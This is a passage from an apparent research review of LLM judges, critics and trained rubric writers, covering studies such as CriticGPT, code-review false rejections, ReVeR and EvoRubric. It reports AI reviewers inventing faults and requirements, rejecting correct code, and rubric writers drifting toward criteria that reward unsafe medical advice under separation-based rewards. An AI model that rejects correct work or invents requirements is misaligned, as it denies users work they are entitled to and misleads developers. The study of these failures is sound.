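| Separate scores | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Side-by-side comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied but reference scores from another source differed. The side-by-side comparison picked the better answer in 78.5% of these pairs, rising from 66.3% for the smallest gaps to 94.1% for the largest. The tied scores had therefore missed many real differences, including some large ones. This is strong evidence against Yagubyan's treatment of close scores as proof of equal quality. The reference scores are also imperfect measures of quality, but arbitrary choices would have matched them only about half the time.

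GPT-5 could declare a tie in this test, so the improvement didn't depend on forcing it to choose. Seeing both answers seems to have helped it notice differences that its scores were too coarse to reflect. The captured improvement is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer.

Judging answers side by side is not reliably better than scoring them separately, even with the same model. Landesberg tested both ways of choosing the best of four answers. GPT-4.1-mini captured 12.3% of the possible improvement when it compared all six pairs and 26.2% when it scored each answer separately. In a small trial with 40 prompts, GPT-5 captured 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with separate scores.

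The harm from an unfounded preference depends on how people use the verdict. A parent who needs one answer loses almost nothing if the judge chooses arbitrarily between two equally good ones. Landesberg's measure reflects this, since it penalizes choosing a slightly worse answer only by the small difference in quality. A leaderboard based on wins, however, counts the same choice as a full win for one model. Requiring a choice therefore works better for picking an answer than for measuring how far apart two models are. For measurement, a judge could still compare the answers but treat small differences as ties, as Deutsch and colleagues propose for translation metrics.

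### Side-by-side viewing in people

People can also give small differences too much weight when they see two options together. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, distinguish joint evaluation, in which people compare options, from single evaluation, in which they consider or experience only one. People often use joint evaluation to choose an option that they will then experience on its own. For example, someone comparing an interesting job with a dull one that pays more can easily see the difference in salary. Once she has taken the dull job, she no longer has the lower salary to compare with hers, but she still has to do the work every day.

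In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of the experiments. In one, people imagined selling different numbers of books. People who saw several outcomes together overpredicted the difference in happiness between selling 80 and 160 books, or 160 and 240, compared with people who considered only one outcome. They did not overpredict differences in kind, such as between selling some books and selling none. FORRT's *Distinction Bias* page, part of an archive of replication attempts, lists the overall result as mixed, so the effect may not appear in every setting.

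The comparison with language models is only an analogy, but it suggests that scoring each answer separately would be a useful check. Most people who ask a chatbot a question see one answer, so separate scoring is closer to their experience. A judge that sees two answers may reward a difference that the reader would never notice, such as seven tips instead of six.

That doesn't always make separate scoring better. Hsee argues that joint viewing helps because some important features are hard to evaluate alone. In one of his experiments, people judged two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. When each person saw only one dictionary, the one that looked new got higher offers, because people could recognise a torn cover but didn't know whether 10,000 entries was a lot. People who saw both offered more for the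 larger, more useful one.

Comparing answers may help a judge check a medicine dose, as with the number of entries. A judge that reads only one answer might accept a dose ten times too high because it looks plausible. If a second answer gave the correct dose, the difference would show that the dose needed checking, though the judge would still have to work out which one was right.

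## Reviewers asked to find faults

A reviewer can exaggerate the faults of a single answer as well as the differences between two. An instruction to list what is wrong with an answer implies that something is wrong with it. If the answer is good, the reviewer has to return an empty list, report something trivial or invent a fault.

### The incentive to report everything

A reviewer who earns one point for each real fault and loses nothing for false ones gains by reporting every suspicion, however weak. Even one with a 10% chance of being right adds 0.1 points on average. Deducting one point for each false report would make it worthwhile to report only suspicions that are more likely than not to be right. But the reviewer could still safely report trivial faults, because they are real. Noticing that an answer about a baby's fever gives no Fahrenheit conversion takes little effort, and it earns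 as much as noticing that the answer delays urgent care. Even in a good answer, which has few serious faults, a reviewer can nearly always find another trivial one.

A reviewer's precision is the share of reported faults that are real, and recall is the share of real faults that the reviewer reports. For example, an answer might make two serious mistakes by telling a parent to give a ten-week-old baby ibuprofen and wait until morning. A reviewer who objects only to the wait has 100% precision and 50% recall. One who objects to both and adds eight invented complaints has 100% recall but 20% precision. If those eight complaints are true but trivial, precision is 100% when any real fault counts and 20% when only serious ones do. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether trivial faults counted as real.

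Precision also falls as the work improves, even if the reviewer doesn't change. When half of all answers are faulty, a reviewer who flags 90% of faulty answers and 10% of sound ones is right about 90% of the answers flagged. When only one answer in 20 is faulty, the same reviewer is right about 32% of them.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI faced this trade-off in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that it trained to write critiques of code. The aim was to help the people who grade ChatGPT's answers, because they were missing errors. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how most of the training examples came about:

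1. A contractor edited an answer from ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review.
2. The contractor checked that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this.
3. The contractor compared three critiques by models with one based on their own description of the bug. They rated each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the bug, missed a severe problem, or contained a nitpick or a "fake problem".
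4. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall rankings, and then trained the critic to score well on that model.

The inserted bug provides a known right answer for measuring recall, but precision has no equivalent. Whether a comment is a nitpick is partly a matter of opinion, and contractors agreed less about such questions than about whether a critique had caught the bug. However, OpenAI told them to favour accurate, concise critiques without nitpicks, so false reports lowered the critic's overall rating.

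On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught more inserted bugs than human reviewers, who typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. But the human critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and invented bugs. CriticGPT produced fewer of both than ChatGPT, and people working with CriticGPT produced fewer than CriticGPT alone but more than people working without it. McAleese and colleagues still considered CriticGPT's rate "quite high".

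In one of their examples, CriticGPT raised both a serious fault and a nitpick. The task was to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside a particular directory. CriticGPT flagged a real security hole, because the code checked only how the file's path began, so a file in a directory with a similar name would pass. It also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, although the task hadn't mentioned writing to them.

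OpenAI could adjust the balance after training by searching over possible critiques. The search forced the critic to quote more passages from the answer and comment on them. It then picked, from 28 samples, the critique with the highest value of

reward model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

A higher modifier adds more to a critique's score for each extra quoted passage, regardless of the comment's content, and only the reward model's score counteracts this. Four settings of the modifier produced critiques that quoted an average of two, three, four and five passages. The longer critiques covered more of the serious problems but also made more spurious claims. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would work best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have required a separate round of data collection and training for each setting.

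They had a good reason to want thoroughness. They ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had already rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since the first covers only answers the critic had flagged. The first figure also implies that about three in four of the reported problems weren't that serious. That may be acceptable when the goal is to find errors that would otherwise go into the training data, but it would be a nuisance for a programmer who has to read every comment.

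### More searching and more false alarms

Newer models face the same trade-off. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had GPT-5.6 Terra check short programs that had passed the tests it could see. Hidden tests showed that 110 were faulty and 150 were correct. A single reading caught 10.7% of the faulty programs on average. Eight readings combined caught 30.0%, but they also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs.

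Dong then added one sentence that told the model to find what the visible tests did not cover. As a result, the share of faulty programs the model flagged rose by 30.9 percentage points, but the share of correct programs it wrongly flagged also rose, by 20.7 points.

A reviewer can also invent requirements because the task is unclear. In another of Dong's experiments, the model checked code for individual steps of scientific problems. When the prompt presented the whole problem as the task, the model flagged 68.7% of the correct steps, sometimes because the step didn't solve the whole problem. Naming the step as the task cut this to 36.0%. The model also flagged fewer of the faulty steps, 72.8% instead of 87.7%, so part of the drop was probably due to greater leniency.

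### The dispute over code review

Developers often ask a reviewer to explain its verdict, hoping to make it more careful. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that this request could instead make a model reject correct code much more often. They took three public collections of short Python problems and paired a correct program with a buggy one for each of more than 700 tasks. Five models then judged whether each program met its written requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for both an explanation and a fix.

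GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs in HumanEval, one of the collections, when it gave only a verdict, and 73.2% with the fullest prompt. The share of buggy programs it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero, so the extra strictness had some benefit. The pattern varied between models. Asking Mistral Small for an explanation alone reduced its false rejections on all three collections, and they rose above the original level only when the prompt also asked for a fix.

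The wording of the fullest prompt may have contributed. The model had to give its verdict first, then an explanation and a fix only if the verdict was no, so it could carry out the rest of the instructions only by answering no. But this can't be the whole cause, because GPT-4o still rejected 58.5% of the correct HumanEval programs when the prompt added only an explanation, which was required after either verdict.

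They also classified 4,190 false rejections by reason. The most common reason, at 48.2%, was an alleged error in the program's logic. In another 14.1%, the model relied on requirements that the task did not contain. Complaints about style or speed were rare. If the programs were correct, the models were mostly inventing faults rather than exaggerating trivial ones.

Many of the programs labelled correct were not. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study in November with six newer models and examined the programs and tests. The tests for MBPP, the largest collection, defined their checks inside a function but never called it. Every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones, so the tests could not expose the programs wrongly labelled correct. MBPP's 533 pairs also covered only 91 distinct requirements. Eight faulty programs labelled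 correct appeared 46 times in total, so a reviewer that rightly rejected one of them could be counted as making several false rejections.

Farrag first removed programs whose labels disagreed with stronger tests, and added Java versions of the HumanEval problems. On this audited set, asking reviewers for an explanation and a fix raised false rejections by 5.4 points (95% interval 4.0 to 6.7). Farrag then looked for inputs that would break the programs labelled correct, concentrating on those the reviewers had rejected. The search exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed the audit. One program was supposed to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7 it returned 6, but 6 factorial is 720, which is not divisible by 7.

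| Correct programs rejected | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original scoring | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's models, original scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's models, corrected labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The two rates in the last row may be slightly too low, because defective programs were less likely to be found if every reviewer accepted them, and any that were missed still count as correct. The rates also depend on which defects are considered important. Twenty-nine of the defective programs fail only at numerical limits, for example when a number is too large for the computer to store exactly. Pointing out such a failure could be valuable in banking software but a nitpick in a classroom exercise. If those 29 programs count as correct, the rates become 5.0% and 8.7%.

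Even with the original programs and scoring, Farrag's models rejected about a third as many correct programs as Jin and Chen's, so bad labels don't explain most of the difference between the two studies. Better models probably account for much of it, but the cause is uncertain because the models, sampling settings and system prompts all changed together. In the same audited test, when the models also had to explain and fix, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. That fuller prompt raised Opus's rate by 1.9 points and Haiku's by 7.8.

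Jin and Chen were right about the direction of the effect. All six of Farrag's main models rejected correct code more often with the fuller prompt, and the proportional increase was similar in both studies. The increase matters much less in practice when the starting rate is low, because it adds fewer wrong rejections.

In the table, Farrag also estimates what a developer gets in return, using the corrected labels and assuming that 10 of every 100 submitted programs are buggy.

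| Per 100 programs | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy programs rejected | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Correct programs rejected | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Fixes that pass the tests | none requested | 9.2 |

Asking for an explanation and fix along with the verdict lowers precision from 75% to 65%, and gives the developer about nine working fixes and two extra false alarms. This is worthwhile if someone reads the reviews, but not if an automatic system uses only the verdict. Asking for the explanation and fix only after a rejection might keep most of the benefit without the extra false alarms, but Farrag did not test this.

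Applying an unchecked fix for an invented fault can also introduce a real one. Of the 121 fixes proposed for programs that still counted as correct after the corrections, 35 failed the tests or did not run. Letting the reviewer run code doesn't guarantee a proper check either. Farrag had a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra do 300 reviews, and it ran commands in 171 of them. In 168 of those, it ran only its own rewritten program, so it could learn whether its fix worked but not whether the original had needed fixing.

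### Serious faults recorded as matters of style

A reviewer can also notice an important fault but record it as trivial, if the criteria have no suitable place for it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports this in a language model that judged conversations with a chatbot taking orders for a coffee company in Singapore. The model judged each conversation on just three criteria: whether the chatbot understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. It could also write a note about any suspected bug.

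The judge wrote such notes on 125 of 220 conversations. In 114, the note described a problem with the contents of the customer's order or with the step where the customer confirms it. The judge scored 113 of these under brand voice. Zhang and colleagues sorted the notes by keyword and did not confirm each alleged defect, so some of the 113 may not be serious faults. But their human reviews of other batches had confirmed many faults of this kind. For example, the judge filed under brand voice a type of conversation in which the customer mentions a dairy allergy and then asks to confirm an order that contains dairy.

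Half of the 30 recurring problems that human reviewers confirmed were in areas without a criterion, such as safety and keeping track of the order. Someone who read only the scores would conclude instead that the chatbot needed a better tone. Adding the missing criteria would give the judge's observations accurate labels, but it wouldn't have been enough here, because the company's automatic check ignored the judge's scores. The check failed a conversation only if the software broke down or violated a fixed rule, and it failed none of the 220 conversations.

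Critiques can give too much space to style even when the criteria are suitable. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used the JETTS benchmark to test whether critiques help a model improve its answers to maths, coding and instruction-following tasks. A judge criticised an answer, the model revised it, and they repeated this up to nine times. None of the six judges that wrote critiques made the process worthwhile. On average, the final answers scored 0.4% to 5.9% below the better of two simpler options, which were keeping the model's default answer and letting the judge choose among ten answers.

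Zhou and colleagues then read more than 100 of the revisions. Some judges praised wrong answers for being easy to follow, so the feedback gave no reason to correct them. Others criticised small matters of style in fully correct answers, and the revisions sometimes made those answers wrong. The paper gives no count of either problem, and the judges were fairly small models that are now old.

### Looking for faults that have become rare

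People can widen their idea of a problem as the problem becomes less common. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) showed this in seven experiments. In the first, 21 students each saw 1,000 dots that ranged from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each one was blue. After 200 dots, the experimenters gradually reduced the share of blue dots from 50% to 6% for some of the students. By the end, these students were calling some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The students who saw a steady share of blue dots did not change their standard.

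The effect persisted when experimenters warned people that blue dots would become rarer and when they paid people to stay consistent. It also appeared with more complex material. In the experiment closest to reviewing, people read 240 research proposals and decided whether to allow each study. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

A preregistered follow-up suggests that the effect depends on whether people learn about their mistakes. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) analysed 51 people who judged dots both with and without feedback, as the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people widened their idea of blue, as in the original study. When they learned after each dot whether they had been right, they became stricter about calling dots blue.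 This may be because people without feedback notice that they are calling dots blue less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice their false alarms.

In a second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, the widening appeared only in people who did the part without feedback before the part with it. Those who received feedback first kept their stricter standard after it stopped. This suggests that telling human reviewers which of their reported faults were false could prevent some nitpicking, although they might then be more likely to miss very rare faults.

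These experiments tested people, and a language model judge that reads each answer in a separate conversation can't drift in the same way, because it has no earlier answers to compare with. Drift could occur when a judge reviews a long batch in one conversation, or when the people who write its criteria keep adding requirements because too few answers fail. The first possibility would be easy to test by placing the same borderline answer after a run of mostly faulty answers and after a run of mostly good ones. If the judge criticised it more often after the good ones, the range of what it counts as a fault would have widened.

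## Rubric writers trained to separate answers

Unlike an instruction to find faults, which affects one review at a time, training changes every rubric a model writes afterwards. Researchers can compare the model's criteria with those of human experts, both before and after training. This makes trained rubric writers the most direct test of whether pressure to separate answers leads to criteria that don't matter.

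Training usually starts with imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce a stronger model's rubrics. Reinforcement learning then repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several rubrics for one question.
2. A judge applies each rubric to a set of answers.
3. A formula turns the scores into a reward for each rubric.
4. The training algorithm makes rubrics with above-average rewards more likely.

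### What each reward pays for

Some rubric writers are rewarded for separating answers, whichever answer scores higher. In GenRubric, Chen and colleagues use the standard deviation of a rubric's scores and of the verdicts on each criterion. In EvoRubric, Guan and colleagues use the share of criteria on which the verdicts differ at all. If only one of eight answers gives a wrong dose of medicine, a rule against that error therefore earns as much in EvoRubric as a rule about thermometer brand that splits the answers evenly. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) uses the variance of the verdicts, p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that meet a criterion, and weights it by the points the writer gave that criterion.

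Other rewards use preference labels, so it also matters which answer scores higher. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) presents ReVeR, which gives a reward of 1 if the preferred answer scores strictly higher and 0 otherwise. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) rewards a rubric for how far it moves a judge towards the preferred answer. The slightly older Rubric-ARM alternates between training the rubric writer and the judge, both on preference labels.

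| System | What the writer sees | What separation earns | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenRubric | Question | Standard deviation, at a low weight | Reward for completeness |
| EvoRubric | Question, eight answers, existing criteria | Share of valid criteria on which verdicts differ | Validity check, agreement between rubrics |
| DynamicRubric | Question, eight answers | Weighted variance of verdicts | Reward for ranking other answers correctly |
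| ReVeR | Question | 1 if the preferred answer scores higher, otherwise 0 | Starts from rubrics based on the task alone |
| C2 | Question, two answers | Size of the judge's shift towards the preferred answer | Judge learns to ignore misleading rubrics |

### Criteria written by contrasting answers

Rubric writers can learn to focus on separating answers before reinforcement learning begins. Rubric-ARM and a related system, Rubric-RM, learned from rubrics written by a stronger model, which had seen a preferred and a rejected answer and proposed criteria to distinguish them. The trained writer sees only the question, but Liu and Wang argue that it may still tend to overlook requirements that both answers met.

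One of Liu and Wang's examples shows how a rubric writer trained this way can invent a requirement. A user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. Human experts wanted an answer that asked for the missing information. Rubric-ARM's main rule instead required the answer to multiply the annual amount by the number of years, although the user had not said that the amount was annual. One answer asked for the interest rate. The other assumed 3% and got the sum wrong by about $46,000. Rubric-ARM's judge preferred the answer with the wrong sum in all three repeats, regardless of which answer came first. Liu and Wang picked this case to illustrate an advantage of their own system, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

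Measuring that requires a record of what matters, made independently of the answers. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides one for 1,147 pairs of answers. For each task, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria from the instruction alone. A senior reviewer then merged the lists, keeping only criteria with consensus and removing subjective or non-essential ones. Most of the final lists have four to six criteria.

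Judges' accuracy was 27 percentage points higher with these human rubrics than with rubrics written by models. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, because the benchmark favours difficult ones, including many in which the worse answer is longer or better formatted. Zhang and colleagues also count any model-written criterion that matches none of the experts' as a hallucination. That term is too strong, because unmatched criteria may be trivial or irrelevant rather than invented, and a few may be good ones missing from the experts' short list.

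A bad rubric can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. Kawabata and Sugawara had GPT-5 rate rubrics for 300 difficult pairs of answers, then gave the rubrics to a judge based on Qwen3-8B. The judge was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a highly rated one and 49.3% with a poorly rated one. Some of this difference follows from the rating method, since GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the preferred answer from the other.

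C2 trains its rubric writer by sampling 16 rubrics for each pair of answers. It keeps the rubric that pushes an untrained judge most strongly towards the right answer and the one that pushes it most strongly towards the wrong answer, then trains the writer to prefer the first. A rubric that picks up a coincidental feature of the preferred answer would count as helpful under this rule. As protection, C2 trains the judge to label rubrics as helpful or misleading and to decide without a rubric that seems misleading. With Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 78.5%, compared with 75.6% when the judge used rubrics from an untrained writer. This improvement is useful, but it doesn't show that the criteria reflect what users need.

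### Hard rules and principles in ReVeR

Liu and Wang designed ReVeR, published in October 2026, to avoid the bias from contrasting answers. Its rubric writer sees only the task. It first reasons about what the user wants, which requirements are binding, and how an answer could fail while still looking relevant. It should keep a criterion only if it follows from the task, very different good answers could meet it, and it would still be useful for answers nobody has written yet.

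Each criterion is either a hard rule, which an answer passes or fails, or a principle, which the judge scores from 0 to 100. The total is

number of hard rules met + (average principle score)/101

The second part is always below 1, so principles affect the order only among answers that meet the same number of hard rules. In the savings example, the answer that asked for the interest rate met both hard rules and scored 2.99. The answer with the wrong sum met one and scored 1.54. The judge can also run short programs to check anything countable, such as a word limit.

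The prompt reserves hard rules for explicit requirements and for facts that would invalidate the whole answer if they were wrong, so a hard rule isn't necessarily important, and importance alone doesn't make something a hard rule. The parent of the feverish baby doesn't ask for advice about doctors, so the writer could make advice to seek urgent care a principle instead. High scores for clarity could then partly make up for leaving that advice out. All hard rules also count equally, unlike in a system with severity weights.

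For the imitation stage, a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote a rubric for each of 41,388 pairs of answers without seeing the answers. It then judged the two answers separately. Liu and Wang kept the 30,310 cases in which the preferred answer scored higher and trained a 4-billion-parameter writer to imitate those rubrics. In the reinforcement learning stage, the writer produced five rubrics for each of 7,118 further questions and was rewarded only when the preferred answer scored strictly higher.

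They compared the rubrics from both stages with the expert criteria for 419 chat questions and 123 instruction-following questions from RubricBench. Precision is the share of generated criteria that match an expert criterion, and recall is the share of expert criteria that the generated rubric covers.

| Rubric writer | Chat: precision | Chat: recall | Instructions: precision | Instructions: recall |
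|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM-8B | 20.3% | 28.9% | 26.4% | 43.8% |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 24.2% | 25.3% | 31.9% | 41.0% |
| ReVeR after imitation | 37.5% | 31.1% | 48.3% | 47.2% |
| ReVeR after reinforcement learning | 29.3% | 27.4% | 39.0% | 39.2% |

Reinforcement learning made ReVeR's rubrics less like the experts' on every measure, although their precision remained higher than that of both systems trained on contrasts. The training rewarded the same condition that Liu and Wang had used to filter the imitation examples, but the filter could only select from rubrics that the stronger model had already based on the task.

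Preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher, barely changed. It fell from 52.7% to 52.3% on the chat questions and rose from 61.0% to 62.1% on the instruction-following ones. Across a wider set of preference benchmarks, the average rose from 68.1% to 69.1%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the second stage had helped slightly.

### Why ties changed the rubrics

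Rubrics still had about five criteria each, but the types of criteria changed. Hard rules fell from 48.2% to 37.8% of the criteria on chat questions and from 66.1% to 52.5% on instruction-following questions. The expert criteria that disappeared included whether the answer was entirely in Spanish and whether it used the five-line form of a limerick. The principles that replaced them were mostly generic. On chat questions, for example, the share of criteria containing the word "accurately" rose from 1.9% to 7.2%.

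Liu and Wang attribute this shift to how the reward treats ties. Suppose a user asks for a reply in Spanish and both answers are in Spanish. A rubric with only that hard rule gives them the same score and earns 0. If the writer adds a principle about being practical, the judge might score one answer 81 and the other 78. The rubric then earns 1 if the preferred answer got 81, and 0 if it got 78, which is no worse than a tie.

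If the hard rules tie on a share t of the pairs, and the principles pick the preferred answer in a share q of those, the principles add tq to the average reward, so even choosing at random would add t/2. If a tie earned half a point, the principles would add only t(q − ½), and choosing at random would add nothing. The version of Kendall's τ that penalised ties in machine translation also rewarded guessing over declaring a tie.

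Hard rules left the two answers tied in 41% to 42% of pairs across the preference benchmarks, and principles favoured the right answer in 58% to 59% of those ties. That is better than chance, so a good rubric should usually include some principles, though they did worse on RubricBench's instruction-following questions.

| Instruction-following pairs | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
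| Tied | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| Decided by hard rules | 60.4% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy when hard rules decided | 75.8% | 77.1% |
| Decided by principles | 35.0% | 43.1% |
| Accuracy when principles decided | 43.4% | 46.5% |

When principles decided these pairs, they were right less than half the time, but even that scores higher than a tie. The writer reduced ties by relying more often on its less accurate criteria, and the gain from fewer ties and the loss from less accurate decisions roughly cancelled out.

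The reward also gives the writer little reason to keep a hard rule that both answers meet, such as the one about Spanish.

This explanation fits the results well, but Liu and Wang did not test it by training a version that gave partial credit for ties, and they trained each model only once. The second stage also used a different collection of preferences, and the writer's reasoning before each rubric became less than half as long. Either change could have contributed to the results. Complete ties were rare even before the second stage, at least on RubricBench, but they could have influenced training more than their frequency suggests, because the algorithm learns only from questions on which the five rubrics earn different rewards.

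### How much the lost precision matters

After reinforcement learning, the rubric writer still identified the main point about as often as before, but its criteria further down the list matched expert criteria less often. On chat questions, the first criterion in each rubric matched an expert criterion 46.9% of the time before training and 45.3% afterwards. For the fourth criterion, the match rate fell from 33.2% to 18.8%.

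Some of the lost precision also comes from differences in wording. For the question "how to drink water", the experts wanted an answer that stayed on the question. The later rubric required "a practical method or technique rather than an unrelated topic", which means nearly the same thing, but the matching procedure rejected it. It also rejected a criterion about "actionable steps", although the experts had asked for specific practical details. The later criteria included more examples in brackets, which may have made them harder to match.

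The new criteria were too broad rather than trivial. Accuracy and practicality matter to almost everyone, but a criterion that only names them gives the judge little information about what this user needs. A rubric about the baby's fever could include both without mentioning the 38°C threshold, and the judge would then have to supply it.

On instruction-following questions, the later version of ReVeR was right on 37.0% of pairs when its rubric covered none of the experts' criteria, 63.6% when it covered two and 72.0% when it covered three. This correlation may not be causal, because some questions may be harder both to write criteria for and to judge. On chat questions, accuracy stayed between 45% and 58% however many expert criteria the rubric covered. The loss of expert criteria therefore seems to matter most when users give explicit instructions. Policies trained on scores from the two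 versions performed about equally well on average, so the scores remained useful for training despite the loss.

### EvoRubric with and without its validity check

EvoRubric's audit shows what can happen when nothing checks whether a requirement is true. One model writes both the answers and the rubrics. For each question, it writes eight answers, then reviews them alongside the existing criteria and writes four sets of new criteria. It is instructed to focus strictly on what makes the answers different, but it may return an empty list if the existing criteria already cover everything.

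Guan and colleagues reward each set of criteria for validity, for separating the answers and for agreeing with the scores of the other sets. The validity reward is the share of criteria that pass the check by a frozen copy of the original model, and it multiplies the other two rewards. Only criteria that pass count towards the separation reward, so an invalid criterion earns nothing for separating answers. If six of ten criteria pass and three of those six separate the answers, the validity reward is 0.6 and the separation reward is 3/6 × 0.6, or 0.3.

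Without the check, the main remaining rewards are for separation and for agreement between sets. Both depend only on the pattern of scores, so a false requirement can earn as much reward as a sound one. After training, three people with experience of medical rubrics audited the learned criteria for 20 medical questions and decided by majority vote whether each criterion was valid.

| Problem | Without the check (192 criteria) | With the check (157 criteria) |
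|---|---|---|
| Conflict with medical facts | 30 | 4 |
| Repeats another criterion | 15 | 2 |
| Unfounded demand about style | 10 | 2 |
| Unfounded demand about length | 10 | 0 |
| Trivial or generic | 5 | 0 |
| Impossible to check | 5 | 0 |
| Total invalid | 75 (39%) | 8 (5%) |

Only 5 of the 75 invalid criteria were trivial. Six times as many conflicted with medical facts, and these are much more dangerous. They include criteria that reward unsafe advice, an unverified diagnosis or agreement with a patient's false belief. Another 20 criteria made irrelevant demands about style or length.

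The audit probably undercounts trivial differences, because its "trivial" category covers generic advice that would suit almost any medical question. But a criterion can be specific and correct yet matter little to the person who asked. In one example, a user with diabetes asks how to store insulin. The fixed criteria cover the right temperature, how long opened insulin keeps, and avoiding sunlight. After comparing the answers, the writer added criteria about how long different types of insulin last, not shaking cloudy insulin, and whether to refrigerate pens. Each could be very useful to some patients, but the user didn't say which type they take or whether they use a pen. EvoRubric scores the fixed and learned criteria separately and adds the two scores, so the added details together can count as much as the basic storage advice.

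Without the check, the share of invalid criteria rose from 12% after the first pass through the data to 24%, 33% and finally 39%. With the check, it rose from 1% to 5%. The checker agreed with the human auditors only 78.5% of the time, but it still prevented most of the invalid criteria.

Part of the growth may come from how EvoRubric stores criteria. It may drop sound criteria once every answer meets them, while a false requirement that keeps separating the answers can stay until newer criteria replace it.

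Twenty questions from one field is a small sample, but the difference between 39% and 5% is too large to dismiss. Guan and colleagues did not audit a version trained on separation alone, or one trained without the reward for separation, so we can't tell from the audit how many of the 75 faults that reward caused. The model may write some bad criteria under any reward. Agreement between sets could also have spread errors, since the same model wrote all four sets, which may share a misconception.

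### Evidence that rewarding separation helps

The same experiments are a strong argument for keeping the reward for separation. Guan and colleagues removed one part of EvoRubric at a time and tested the resulting models on two medical benchmarks.

| Version, with Qwen3-8B | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.19 | 49.25 |
| Trained with fixed rubrics | 38.89 | 52.95 |
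| Full EvoRubric | 45.13 | 53.75 |
| Without the reward for separation | 38.92 | 51.11 |
| Without the validity check | 43.13 | 47.81 |

On HealthBench, removing the reward for separation eliminated almost all of the advantage over fixed rubrics. Removing the validity check lowered the HealthBench score by only two points, but it lowered the LLMEval-Med score to below its level before training. A developer who tested only on HealthBench could conclude that the check did not matter much, even though about two in five of the learned criteria were invalid without it.

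GenRubric's results suggest that a rubric writer can learn to separate answers well without much direct reward for it. The main reward is for completeness. To calculate it, a fixed model writes an answer guided by each rubric, and all the answers are then scored with all the rubrics for that question. Each rubric's reward is the average score its own answer receives. A rubric that covered only thermometer brands would probably lead to a poor answer about the baby's fever, and that answer would score low on the other rubrics.

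Chen and colleagues tested the rubrics on 700 questions, each with eight answers and an expert rubric. They added the parts of the reward one at a time.

| Reward for the 8B model | Rank correlation with expert rubrics | Top answer agrees with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.324 | 27.4% |
| Completeness | 0.438 | 37.3% |
| + spread of the rubric's scores | 0.444 | 34.8% |
| + spread of each criterion's verdicts | 0.443 | 34.4% |
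| + penalty for repeated verdicts | 0.452 | 37.6% |

Completeness accounts for nearly all the improvement. Adding both rewards for spread raised the correlation by 0.005 and lowered agreement on the top answer by 2.9 percentage points, and either change could be due to chance. The full combination did best, but only with low weights on the extra parts. Tripling the weight on the spread of the rubric's scores reduced the correlation to 0.417. Tripling the repetition penalty also reduced it, to 0.428, so some of the harm may come from giving completeness a smaller share of the reward.

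The finished model was also better at telling good answers apart. Among the three answers that experts rated highest for each question, its correlation with the expert ranking was still weak at 0.209, compared with 0.024 for the base model and 0.171 for GPT-5.2. Its rubrics were also about five times as long as the base model's, and the added length alone could have reduced ties. Chen and colleagues compared rankings rather than individual criteria, so their results don't show whether the longer rubrics contain unfounded requirements.

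The most favourable result for rewarding spread directly comes from *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric*. The paper acknowledges that this reward ignores which answers score higher and could favour "superficial splits". The full method therefore adds a reward for correctly ranking seven other answers, which the rubric writer does not see. Average accuracy on six preference benchmarks was 37.8% before training, 52.7% with the ranking reward alone, 56.9% with the spread reward alone and 58.1% with both.

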